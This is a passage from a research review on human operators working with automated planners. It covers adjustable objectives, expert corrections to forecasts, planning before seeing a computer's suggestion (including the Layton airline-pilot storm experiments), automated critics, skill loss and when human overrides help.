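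Operators who could select only one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the top priority. But three of them destroyed a target while their orders forbade it. Clare's team suggests that having to change the objective so often made mistakes more likely. Four of the ten operators complained in writing about the one-goal limit.

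Changing the objective did not noticeably add to the operators' workload. All three groups spent about the same share of the mission busy and rated themselves about equally busy. In the changing mission, operators who could combine goals answered two text messages faster than those with a fixed objective, which suggests they had some attention to spare. They were also better at correcting the labels of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They rated their own performance highest, although their results were no better. In an earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) had expected adjustable goals to save operators some of the mental steps of evaluating a plan.

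These differences are hard to attribute to control alone. The fixed objective contained different goals, mainly assigning as many important tasks as possible and reducing the time vehicles took to switch between them. Clare's group also chose the five adjustable goals because they matched the measures operators knew they would be judged on. An operator with less convenient options might do worse. One participant who could choose freely among all five still wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

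An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare's group summarises, shows a problem with measuring this kind of control. Six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft, with instructions to hit valuable targets quickly. The plans that scored best on value and time came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered how much risk to accept. The lower-scoring plans may have been worse, or they may have been good plans for a goal that the researchers did not score.

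Setting priorities is harder when several organisations share the same aircraft. *Designing collaborative automated planners for dynamically changing environments* (Truxler, Roth and colleagues, 2012) describes a transport scheduler that shows each request's relative priority and compares total demand with the resources available. Before moving a shipment up the list, users can see whose cargo would have to wait.

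*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display designed for fighter pilots who also manage several unmanned aircraft. The pilots set objectives and priorities, and the planner proposes plans for them to compare. Each plan has an expected success rate that combines how well it meets the objectives with how risky it is. In one example, a plan that meets 60% of the objectives at a risk level of 80% gets a success rate of 40%. This rate depends on how the software weighs objectives against risk, and a pilot might want to change that weighting. The paper covers comparing plans in much more detail than entering priorities, and fighter pilots have not yet evaluated the design.

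### How large should the correction be?

An operator may know which fact is missing but misjudge how much it matters. Most of the evidence on this comes from forecasting, where a person and an algorithm predict a number such as product demand. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) begins with a puzzle that dates back to at least 1954: simple algorithms often predict better than experts, yet experts still make most high-stakes predictions. One possible reason is that experts have private information, meaning information missing from the algorithm's data. A doctor, for example, can notice things about a patient that aren't in the electronic record.

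*Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019) found signs that physicians have information missing from hospital data. Models that combined physicians' forecasts with hospital data predicted the length of operations better than models that used either alone.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) also offers a general test for whether an expert is using information that algorithms miss. It groups cases that a chosen family of algorithms cannot usefully tell apart. If an expert's forecasts still track the outcomes closely enough within such a group, the expert must be using something that none of those algorithms can fully account for. Suppose the records for fifty jobs look identical, and a dispatcher predicts which will run late. If those jobs do tend to run late, the dispatcher probably knows something that is missing from the records.

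The dispatcher can pass this knowledge on by giving a complete forecast, which the algorithm then uses as an input, or by saying how far the algorithm should adjust its own forecast to allow for information that only the dispatcher has. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared these two methods in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and experiments with students and online workers supported this.

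A simplified model shows why. In it, a job's true length is u + v, where the algorithm can calculate u from its data and only the dispatcher knows about v. A dispatcher who forecasts the whole length can misjudge both u and v, while one who adjusts the algorithm's estimate can misjudge only v.

Suppose v varies between jobs with a variance of 1, and the errors are independent. If an answer contains errors with a total variance of n, the best use of it still leaves an error variance of n/(1 + n). The table assumes that the error in judging u has a variance of 1:

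| Variance of the error in judging v | Left after an adjustment | Left after a complete forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The adjustment is better in both rows, but its advantage shrinks from 1/2 to 1/6 when the dispatcher is also unsure about v. If the dispatcher judged u without error, the two questions would work equally well. Ibrahim's group found the same pattern in their models.

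People don't naturally adjust forecasts this way. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight every time. Suppose the planner predicts four hours for each of two jobs and the dispatcher predicts six. For the first job, the dispatcher knows that a locked gate will add two hours. For the second, six is only a guess, and four is right. An equal-weight average gives five hours for both, so the dispatcher changes the first forecast too little and the second too much.

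In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average those forecasts with their own, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%. Ibrahim's group had recommended a similar question, so both studies favour asking people for the effect of what they alone know.

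Neither study tested plans, where an error in the correction can have no effect at all or change the whole plan. Suppose crew A is fully licensed, but roadworks on its way to job 1 will add three hours if A does that job. The other crews would take a different road. The 10-hour plan will really take 13 hours, so the 12-hour plan is now the best. What happens depends on what the dispatcher does with this knowledge:

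| What the dispatcher does | Plan | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a delay of 3 hours | A2-B3-C1 | 12 |
| Enters 2.5 hours | A2-B3-C1 | 12 |
| Splits the difference and enters 1.5 hours | A1-B2-C3 | 13 |
| Adds 3 hours to the planner's total | A1-B2-C3 | 13 |

The dispatcher does not need an exact figure, because entering any delay of more than two hours leads to the right plan. Adding three hours to the planner's total instead gives an accurate forecast for the worse plan. That is enough if the dispatcher only needs to tell customers when the crews will finish, but the planner can rearrange the work only if it gets the delay as an input.

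### Finding out what the planner ignored

An operator who doesn't know what the planner has accounted for may adjust for a factor it already included, or fail to adjust for one it left out. The MITRE guide requires automation to show users what it left out. But no program can list everything outside its model. Singh's planner did not model fog, for example, so it could not have listed fog as a missing factor.

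Software can list what it uses and assumes more easily than what it leaves out. Singh's planner, for example, assumed that every aircraft had enough resources to complete its mission and that the tasks could happen in any order. If the screen had shown the first assumption next to the plan, an operator who had just heard that two aircraft were low on fuel would have known at once that something was wrong. The software can also flag information it received but did not use, such as a weather report that none of its constraints refers to.

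Balakrishnan's group tested such a list. In their second experiment, people could see which information the algorithm used but not how it used it, and their prediction error fell by 25%. The list helped them judge when they had something to add. This suggests a planner can usefully guide operators without explaining its calculations, although the experiment again involved demand forecasts.

A long list of inputs may be too much to read during a mission, so designers may have to choose which ones to highlight. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) examines this choice when designers don't know what private information the user has. It proves that the highlighting that works best for a user with no private information also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the worst case is a user who has none.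 The proof assumes a "sophisticated" user who draws the right conclusions from what the software highlights, which people who respond to every forecast by averaging don't do.

Software also has to show when it can't act on something the operator has entered. MITRE tested its guidance on a prototype called Advanced IMPACT, which helps people command several unmanned vehicles. McDermott and colleagues report that users needed to see more clearly why the software could not satisfy soft constraints they had selected. They also found that a vehicle with a failed sensor continued its task until the operator noticed the failure.

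## Should people make their own plan before seeing the computer's?

An operator can often enter a fact that the model lacks, but first has to notice that it is missing. Seeing a finished plan may make that harder. Planning independently first is one possible remedy.

Suppose again that crew A has no licence for job 1 and the model doesn't include this. The dispatcher knows it but isn't thinking about it. If the planner's 10-hour plan appears first, the dispatcher may check the total, see nothing wrong and approve it. A dispatcher who first assigns the jobs by hand has to decide what A will do, and so is likely to remember the licence and arrive at the 12-hour plan. When the planner's version then appears, the dispatcher can see that it saves time partly by giving job 1 to A.

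The drawback is that people planning by hand miss good plans that a search would find. An experiment with airline pilots shows both effects.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked thirty airline pilots to re-plan four flights. This is the experiment behind the warning by Smith and colleagues that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change. In each case the plane had already taken off, and storms lay on or near its route. The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each version of the software:

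- The sketching group drew routes by clicking on navigation points on a map. The computer recommended altitudes and calculated arrival times and fuel.
- The limits group could also set the worst turbulence and precipitation they would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic group had both tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

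Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training, and the pilots thought aloud as they worked. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten:

| Flight | Choice | Sketching | Limits | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Did not go north, the faster way | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
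| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

No group made a plan first and then saw the computer's. The sketchers never saw a suggested route, so the experiment tests the effect of having a suggestion more directly than the effect of its timing.

### Choosing one leg at a time

The flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, faced a line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over. All thirty pilots went around the north side of it. The computer's route began turning south early and passed close to where the forecast put the storm. Nearly everyone in the limits and automatic groups took that route, but six of the ten pilots in the sketching group stayed farther north.

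Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with groups this small. If the version of the software made no difference, a split at least as uneven as two pilots out of ten against nine out of ten would occur about one time in 200, according to Fisher's exact test.

The pilots' comments suggest what happened. To sketch a northern route, a pilot had to choose one navigation point at a time. At one of these points, he could continue along the north side of the storm or turn towards the destination. Pilots zoomed in to make this choice, and the enlarged map showed how close the turning leg came to the forecast storm. They then considered what would happen if the storm moved farther north or east than expected, and many chose the more cautious leg. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

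Eighteen of the twenty pilots in the other groups judged the computer's whole route on a map of the United States, where it looked fine. All ten sketchers displayed the jet routes, the airways that planes normally follow, but only five pilots in the automatic group did.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Knowing that pilots trusted the computer too much doesn't help a designer decide what to change. The leg-by-leg account suggests giving the pilot a reason to look closely at the part of the map where a forecasting error would matter.

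The researchers had overlooked the same uncertainty. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about unreliable forecasts, but they had not foreseen that sketchers would fly farther north on this flight. They concluded that designers need to work through specific scenarios in detail and test their designs on users.

The cautious routes were not clearly better, since the computer's route was also reasonable. Two sketchers left the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel, while the computer found an efficient turning point. Sketching did lead to more exploration. Four sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm, and nobody in the other two groups examined more than one side in detail.

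### What the sketchers missed

On the flight from Oakland to Joliet, a pilot could pass the storm on either side. The southern storm cell looked smaller, but the southern route had a headwind, while the northern route had a tailwind. Four sketchers went south. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

Three sketchers never opened the wind map, so they did not realise there was a headwind. The limits group opened it even less, only three of ten, yet nine went north. The computer found them a good route without their having to study the wind.

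Drawing more routes did not always help. Eight of the ten sketchers drew both northern and southern routes, so at least two of the four who went south had also drawn a northern one.

The evidence for this disadvantage of sketching is weaker than Layton and colleagues suggest. They report a p-value below 0.044 from a chi-square test, which is unreliable with counts this small. An exact test on the three groups gives about 0.09. Comparing the sketchers with the other twenty pilots combined gives 0.03, so the result depends on how one groups the pilots.

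Dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, also accept inefficient routes in their ordinary work. When a planned route runs into significant weather, they are typically satisfied with any company route around it, according to *An Experimental Evaluation of Weather Avoidance using Route Optimization* (Dorneich, Olofinboba and colleagues, 2002). A planner that searches for a better route could save fuel even if its suggestions sometimes need correcting.

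### When the computer's suggestion was poor

The flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio was the hardest. Storms covered a wide area, and some reached 43,000 feet, while the plane could climb only to 33,000. The computer's answer depended on the limits:

| Weather allowed | Computer's route |
|---|---|
| No turbulence or precipitation | East, between two severe storms |
| Light turbulence and precipitation | West, the better choice |

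The strictest limits produced the poor route because the planner treated the forecast as certain. The forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation in the gap between the two storms. But summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged. An operator who sets strict weather limits would reasonably expect a safer plan, but these limits applied only to the forecast weather. A required distance from severe storms would have better matched what a cautious pilot wanted.

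The automatic version used the strictest limits, so its pilots saw the eastern route first, and four of ten took it. Nine of the ten explored more than one general direction in detail, so at least three of the four who took the eastern route had looked at an alternative. Five sketchers and three pilots in the limits group explored more than one direction in detail.

Several of these pilots made the same mistake. They produced a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected the route. They had no other plausible alternative, so they kept the eastern route. They showed no sign of considering what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong.

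Psychologists call this way of choosing elimination by aspects. A person discards an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other merits against the alternatives'. One pilot in the automatic group rejected a western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet. A pilot in the limits group also found moderate turbulence near the end of his western route, but raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. In the debriefing, the pilot who had rejected the western route said he would prefer it after all.

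The one sketcher who took the eastern route made a similar mistake without any suggestion from the computer. He chose each leg by looking at nearby storms and never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. He was also looking at the forecast when he should have been looking at the current weather, so he saw storms south of Pueblo, early in the flight, that had not yet formed. Planning one leg at a time had drawn pilots' attention to the uncertain forecast on the Portland flight, but here it kept this pilot from comparing whole routes.

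If he had then compared his plan with the computer's, the two plans would have agreed. An operator should therefore be careful about treating agreement as confirmation, particularly when both plans rely on the same forecast.

Other sketchers had trouble finding a good route. Two made six attempts each before settling on one. Another's route went around the eastern edge of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route.

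### How reliable is "four times as many"?

The headline figure from Smith and colleagues compares the four automatic pilots who took the eastern route with the one sketcher who did. Five of these twenty pilots chose it in total. If the software made no difference, the probability that exactly k of the five would be sketchers is

C(10,k) · C(10,5−k) / C(20,5)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The splits at least as uneven as the one observed have k equal to 0, 1, 4 or 5. Their combined probability is

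(252 + 2,100 + 2,100 + 252) / 15,504 ≈ 0.30

A difference this large would appear about three times in ten by luck alone. If one more sketcher had chosen the eastern route, only twice as many pilots in the automatic group as in the sketching group would have chosen it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74% for the automatic group and from under 1% to about 45% for the sketchers. A study would need roughly 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 10% and 40%.

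The result is still worth taking seriously because the researchers had predicted that some automatic pilots would accept the eastern route, and because the Portland flight gives much stronger evidence that the software changed how pilots handled uncertainty. The experiment makes it plausible that an early suggestion can lead people to a poor plan, but it can't show how often this happens.

The order of the flights may have contributed too. Every pilot handled them in the same order, so the automatic group had seen two sensible suggestions before the poor one. If they had started with the San Antonio flight, they might have examined the suggestion more critically.

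### When pilots disagree for good reasons

On the flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the pilot had to avoid an isolated storm near Dallas, and far fewer routes were plausible. The northern route was shorter, but it broke pilots' common rule of passing upwind of thunderstorms, and the storm was moving slowly northeast. The three groups did not differ significantly on this flight.

Ten of the thirty pilots took a southern route. They used 368 pounds (about 2%) more fuel and took three minutes longer, but were less likely to encounter the storm. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right. They recommend letting people build their own alternatives even when the computer offers suggestions, since pilots differ in their preferences and in how they expect a storm to behave.

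An independent plan may therefore differ from the computer's because of a preference rather than a missing fact or a mistake. The operator could then add that preference as a soft constraint or choose the independent plan.

### The same test with dispatchers

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) draws on both groups, 57 people in all, and concludes that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and compare solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

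Smith describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual safeguard for a brittle system. But if the system's suggestion changes how the person sees the problem, their check on the system is less independent than it appears.

The finding is more general because it includes dispatchers, who do a different job from pilots. But both experiments used the same software, so it is unclear how much the effect depends on that software's displays and on these particular storms.

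### Three ways to divide the work

A person can plan first, the computer can plan first, or the person can draft a plan for the computer to criticise. Each arrangement guards against different mistakes:

| Order | What it helps with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person plans, then sees the computer's plan | The person examines the problem without a suggestion in view | Planning takes longer, and the person may defend a poor plan |
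| The computer plans, then the person reviews it | The person quickly gets an efficient plan | The person may keep a poor suggestion by default |
| The person drafts, then the computer criticises | The computer can catch oversights in the person's plan | The critic may lack the same facts as the planner |

The MITRE guide allows all three. It requires that people can plan independently, and recommends that automation support their thinking with reminders, critiques and a first analysis to "seed" it.

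People can do a first analysis themselves without making a full plan. Layton and colleagues propose a map on which the pilot can hide or dim every jet route with more than light turbulence. The pilot would have fewer legs to consider but would still choose each leg of the route, and so would still have a reason to look closely at the weather. The threshold would need to be set carefully, because hiding every route with any turbulence or precipitation would have removed the better route to San Antonio.

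They also suggested having the computer show the best route in each general direction, such as one north of a storm and one south of it. The pilot would then have to look for differences between the routes. They had not tested this and warned that people might fixate on the routes displayed, miss a better one, or fail to notice that one was poor.

A reminder would suit the Oakland flight. Software can detect when a pilot is about to select a route without having opened the wind map, and display the headwind then. This requires much less knowledge than planning the route and leaves the choice of direction to the pilot.

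### Letting the computer criticise

A critic is a program that takes a person's partial or finished plan and comments on it. It can work with limited knowledge, because it may be able to detect a particular fault even if it can't produce a good plan. A program given only the minimum safe distance from a thunderstorm, for example, can still warn about a route that passes too close.

RADAR, a research system from Arizona State University, applies this arrangement to planning. A person drafts a plan, such as a response to a fire, and an automated planner checks whether the steps can work. The planner can also suggest how to complete the draft.

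In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues found that medical technologists who had a critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than others who had no decision support. Both groups had to identify antibodies in four cases. This is evidence that critics improve people's work, but the task was diagnosis rather than planning. The comparison also doesn't show whether criticising a person's answer works better than suggesting one at the start.

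A critic can have the same faults as the planner. One that used the flight planner's forecast and strictest weather limits would have approved the eastern route to San Antonio and flagged the western one, reinforcing the mistake that several pilots made. A critic that checked how close each route came to severe storms could have warned both the pilot who drew the eastern route and those who accepted it from the computer.

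The wording of a criticism also matters. Suppose the dispatcher drafts the 12-hour crew plan because A has no licence for job 1. If that fact is missing from the critic's data, the critic could display "A1-B2-C3 would save two hours." This is a suggestion rather than a criticism, and it may persuade the dispatcher to change a correct plan. The critic could instead display the hours for each assignment and the question "Why isn't A on job 1?", which would prompt the dispatcher to enter the missing fact.

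People may also change how they work to avoid criticism. Professional designers of telephone interfaces who used a critic anticipated its comments and took steps to prevent them. This can improve a plan if the critic checks something important, but it can also lead people to neglect goals the critic doesn't measure.

In airline planning, suggestions can also arrive while a person is still working. Aerospace America describes Flyways, software that alerts dispatchers to possible improvements as they plan a route. It might report that a small change would bring better winds and shorten the flight by seven minutes. During a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, and the airline then licensed the software.

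The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the dispatchers rejected the right suggestions. Some of the 68% they didn't accept may have conflicted with facts that only the dispatcher knew, and others may have been good suggestions made at a bad time. Recording the reason for each rejection would help separate these cases and give developers a list of facts the model lacks.

### Planning by hand to keep the skill

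People who never plan by hand may also become worse at judging or replacing the computer's plans. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* describes an experiment with five flight-planning trials, held two weeks apart over eight weeks. Everyone planned manually in the first and last trials. In the three practice trials between them, one group planned manually, another used automation, and a third alternated between the two.

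The group that practised only with automation lost the most skill and had the highest workload. The group that practised manually lost the least skill, and the group that alternated fell in between. Organisations that expect staff to take over when a planner fails therefore have a reason to schedule some manual planning, even when the planner works well.

A dispatcher who wants to practise planning, rather than check today's plan, can route an old flight without delaying a real one and then compare the result with the computer's route. Past cases where the planner failed would also give the dispatcher practice in recognising what its model leaves out.

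### When is an independent plan worth the effort?

The pilots' results give a rough estimate of how much extra fuel it would take to avoid a poor route by having people sketch their own instead of showing them a suggestion. On the Oakland flight, four of ten sketchers used about 3% more fuel, an average of 1.2% across the group, while everyone in the automatic group took the efficient route. On the San Antonio flight, sketching reduced the share of pilots who took the poor eastern route from 40% to 10%.

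Suppose every flight resembles one of these two. If q is the share that resemble the San Antonio flight, the extra fuel per poor route avoided, measured in flights' worth of fuel, is

0.012 · (1 − q) / (0.30 · q)

| Flights per 100 with a poor suggestion | Poor routes avoided | Extra fuel per poor route avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 4 flights' worth |
| 10 | 3 | 0.36 flights' worth |
| 50 | 15 | 0.04 flights' worth |

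The calculation leaves out people's time and the extra fuel that sketchers used on the San Antonio flight, and the 30-point reduction in poor routes may be due to chance. Even so, the cost of avoiding one poor route differs a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows. Requiring an independent plan for every flight would be expensive if poor suggestions are rare. An airline could instead require one when storms are changing quickly or when the planner's route depends on a narrow gap between them, and show the computer's route first on routine flights.

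## Does operator control produce better plans?

An operator who changes a plan to avoid a storm has helped on that flight, but may have made several good plans worse in the same month. Researchers therefore have to compare results over many plans, and the answer depends heavily on the baseline they choose.

### Better than what?

Suppose the dispatcher of the three crews plans ten days of work. On eight days the planner's model is correct. On the other two, crew A has no licence for job 1, but the model doesn't include this. If A does job 1, another crew has to redo the work, and the day takes 18 hours in total.

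When each works alone, the dispatcher finds the 12-hour plan and the planner returns the 10-hour plan every day. When they work together, the dispatcher reviews the planner's plan and switches to the 12-hour plan on three days. On one of those days A really has no licence, but on the other two nothing is wrong with the planner's plan.

| Who plans | Average hours according to the model | Average actual hours |
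|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher alone | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Planner alone | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Dispatcher and planner together | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| Better of the two plans every day | 10.4 | 10.4 |

In actual hours, the dispatcher and the planner together do slightly better than either alone. Always picking the better plan would have saved 1.2 hours a day compared with the planner alone, but the dispatcher saved only 0.2. The dispatcher's plans scored worse in the model because it counts a day with an unlicensed crew as a 10-hour success.

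A study that only compares the dispatcher working with the planner to the dispatcher working alone would find a saving of 0.6 hours. Most of that comes from the planner, which saves 0.4 hours without any help.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites evidence that algorithmic assistants repeatedly fail to improve human decisions. It notes that designers often focus on predicting outcomes and don't model how a recommendation will change the person's decision.

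Few planning studies compare people alone, the planner alone and the two together. Kim's group did, but the Human-Guided Search experiments mainly compared guided searches with unguided ones. Both scored plans by the computer's own objective, while Singh's group used a second model that included facts the planner lacked. The airlift evaluation by Roth's group compared new displays with an older tool, so it didn't test control over a planner.

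### Planning a walk on the Moon

Apollo 14 astronauts had to replan a walk to the rim of a crater with only a paper map. They struggled to tell where they were, partly because of the lighting. They fell behind schedule and gave up on reaching the rim. In *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, Marquez and Cummings (2008) asked 27 people, mostly graduate students, to plan walks over the same terrain.

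The aim was to keep the light favourable. The harder of two objectives scored the light at each point as

(cos 2θ + 2) · (cos 2φ + 2)

where θ is the angle between the sun's compass direction and the direction of travel, and φ is the sun's elevation minus the slope of the ground. The score is lowest, at 1, when the sun is overhead relative to the slope and its compass direction is at right angles to the path. It is highest, at 9, when the sun is level with the slope and straight ahead or behind. The easier objective used only the second bracket. Marquez and Cummings chose these objectives because people rarely plan a walk around the sun, whereas anyone can look for a short route.

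Every route had to pass through a marked area. In one version of the software, people chose all the waypoints and the computer calculated the route's cost. In the other, they chose a single waypoint in the marked area, and the computer found the lowest-cost route through that waypoint to the goal. People could edit the route in both versions.

| | People chose every waypoint | People chose one waypoint |
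|---|---|---|
| Extra cost, easier objective | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| Extra cost, harder objective | 15.5% | 0.25% |
| Average time | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The extra cost is measured against the planner's own lowest-cost route, so the planner alone would have scored zero, and people could at best match it. The experiment shows that people optimise an unfamiliar objective badly by hand, but it can't show whether they add anything to a planner. A program could also have chosen the waypoint by trying every point in the marked area. On a real expedition, an astronaut might choose it for the rocks there, whose value the objective doesn't measure.

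The four questions tested whether participants understood the problem, such as how the cost would change if the sun moved. 81% of participants answered at least three correctly when they chose every waypoint, compared with 41% when the computer did most of the work. People who chose every waypoint spent between 40% and 50% of their time adjusting routes, which probably taught them how the cost varied. People using the more automated version tended to discard a route and request another.

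Everyone used the more automated version last, after practising on the other, which may explain some of the improvement in cost and time. Practice should also have helped with the questions, so the lower scores are more surprising, but each trial had different questions and the later ones may have been harder.

### When there is little time

In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, described in a review by Marquez and Cummings, people replanned a route with different levels of automation and time limits of 20 to 125 seconds. The most automated version suggested a complete route that met the constraints and avoided hazards but wasn't the best possible. This helped most when people had less than 30 seconds. With more time, the differences between versions generally shrank, and at around one minute people did worse with more automation.

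The review also covers an experiment by Chen and Pritchett, who asked pilots to plan an emergency landing in one of three ways:

- with paper charts
- with software for building and checking a plan
- with the same software and a plan already loaded

Pilots did worst when they had the software but no loaded plan, and best when they adopted a loaded plan, though not significantly better than with paper charts. So a tool that gives an operator more control can produce worse results than no tool, perhaps because using it takes time in an emergency. Chen and Pritchett still favoured loading a plan, because a few pilots couldn't produce a satisfactory one themselves. But when a plan was loaded, some pilots failed to improve a mediocre one or accepted wrong information from the software.

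### Four aircraft and one operator

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, studied time pressure over a longer mission. At MIT, twelve people each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft that had to destroy targets on a schedule. Most were military officers or trainees. Each person used one of four versions of the software, so there were only three people per version:

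| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and suggested delaying particular targets |
| Super active | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

Participants each flew two half-hour missions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. They earned points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for mistakes.

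Users of the super active version scored highest, and their aircraft spent the least time waiting for the operator. In the busier mission, they scored significantly higher than users of the active version, but not significantly higher than users of the other two. The super active version automated only arming and firing. Its operators still changed the routes and reassigned targets, and they had more time to do so because they no longer had to carry out every strike. The result therefore doesn't show that people do best when they give up control.

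In 24 missions, there were eight catastrophic errors, meaning strikes on targets that the orders had ruled out. The manual version had the most, and the differences between versions were far from significant (p = 0.878). These results don't support the warning in the report's summary that the super active version led to more of these errors. There were too few strikes to determine whether a veto is safe.

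The penalty for destroying a forbidden target was 45 points, the value of an average target, so one correct strike could make up for it. Few commanders would accept that exchange, and a much larger penalty might change the ranking of the versions.

### Why the collaborative aid did not help

The active version had the worst scores in the busy mission. Mitchell and colleagues had expected it to do well, because other studies had found that collaborative automation outperformed both manual and highly automated systems.

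Operators could ask headquarters to move a target's deadline, and headquarters was more likely to agree to early requests. The active version highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and suggested which deadline to move. Its users made more of these requests than anyone else. Some kept asking until the last moment, when approval was unlikely, while other aircraft waited. Moving one deadline also affected the aircraft's later targets, and the computer's suggestions sometimes solved one conflict but created another.

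According to Mitchell and colleagues, the highlighting led people to try to improve the whole schedule when they had time to deal with only the next few minutes. People with the plain table moved a deadline only when they were about to miss it, and did about as well as those with the timeline.

Users of the passive and active versions often watched the timeline so closely that they neglected the map, and some flew aircraft through areas where the enemy could fire on them.

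These observations suggest that an aid should limit how far ahead people must plan when time is short, or at least show how uncertain its predictions are. The active version did neither, so a better design might have given a different result. With three users, one or two who overused the delay button could also have determined the outcome.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Laboratory studies usually score plans with a formula the researchers chose, while field studies can measure what happened when staff changed a plan at work. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where packers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and in what order to pack the items. The algorithm is designed to minimize empty space. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages,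 which increased packing time.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these changes. In an "information deviation", the worker has a better solution because they know something the algorithm doesn't. A packer might see that a jacket will squash into a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the worker is reluctant to follow a complicated instruction. The packer may take a larger box because fitting everything into the prescribed one would be fiddly.

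According to Imdahl's slides summarising the study, about three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took 50% longer when workers changed the box. Awkward packages may take longer to pack in any box, so the 50% figure may overstate the delay caused by the change.

A field experiment gives firmer evidence. Sun's team built a new algorithm that took workers' likely changes into account, then randomly assigned orders to it or to Alibaba's original one. Sun and colleagues report the results for the packages that the new algorithm targeted:

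- Workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of packages, down from 29.5%.
- Average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The experiment shows that a planner can do better by learning where people will depart from its plans. A plan that looks slightly worse may save time if people will follow it. The experiment didn't test whether the company should stop workers from changing the box, because both groups could still do so.

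### Which overrides help?

An operator doesn't have to be right most of the time for overrides to be worthwhile. If a correct override saves G hours and a mistaken one costs L, overrides help on average when the share that are correct is greater than

L / (G + L)

The three-crew dispatcher saves six hours with each override that catches a missing licence and loses two with each that changes a good plan, so the overrides save time overall only if more than a quarter of them are correct. One in three was correct, so the dispatcher helped a little. If each needless change had lost six hours instead of two, the same dispatcher would have made things worse.

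*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research on forecasts at a large retailer, which suggests when human judgement is likely to help. Managers improved the forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. Overrides made the forecasts worse when managers were responding to pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. These findings concern forecasting rather than planning, but any improvement or error in a forecast would carry over to a planner that uses it.

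People also override an algorithm out of habit. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on ordering stock, found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. Some of these managers may have known about a local event or a late lorry. But when people both delay and rush orders, they may just be following their own routine.

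Even experienced professionals can be bad at deciding when to override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who set bail with an algorithm's advice. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. Bail decisions are predictions about one person at a time, so the figure doesn't carry over to schedules or routes. Still, the study suggests keeping separate records for each operator, because an average can hide a few people whose overrides are valuable.

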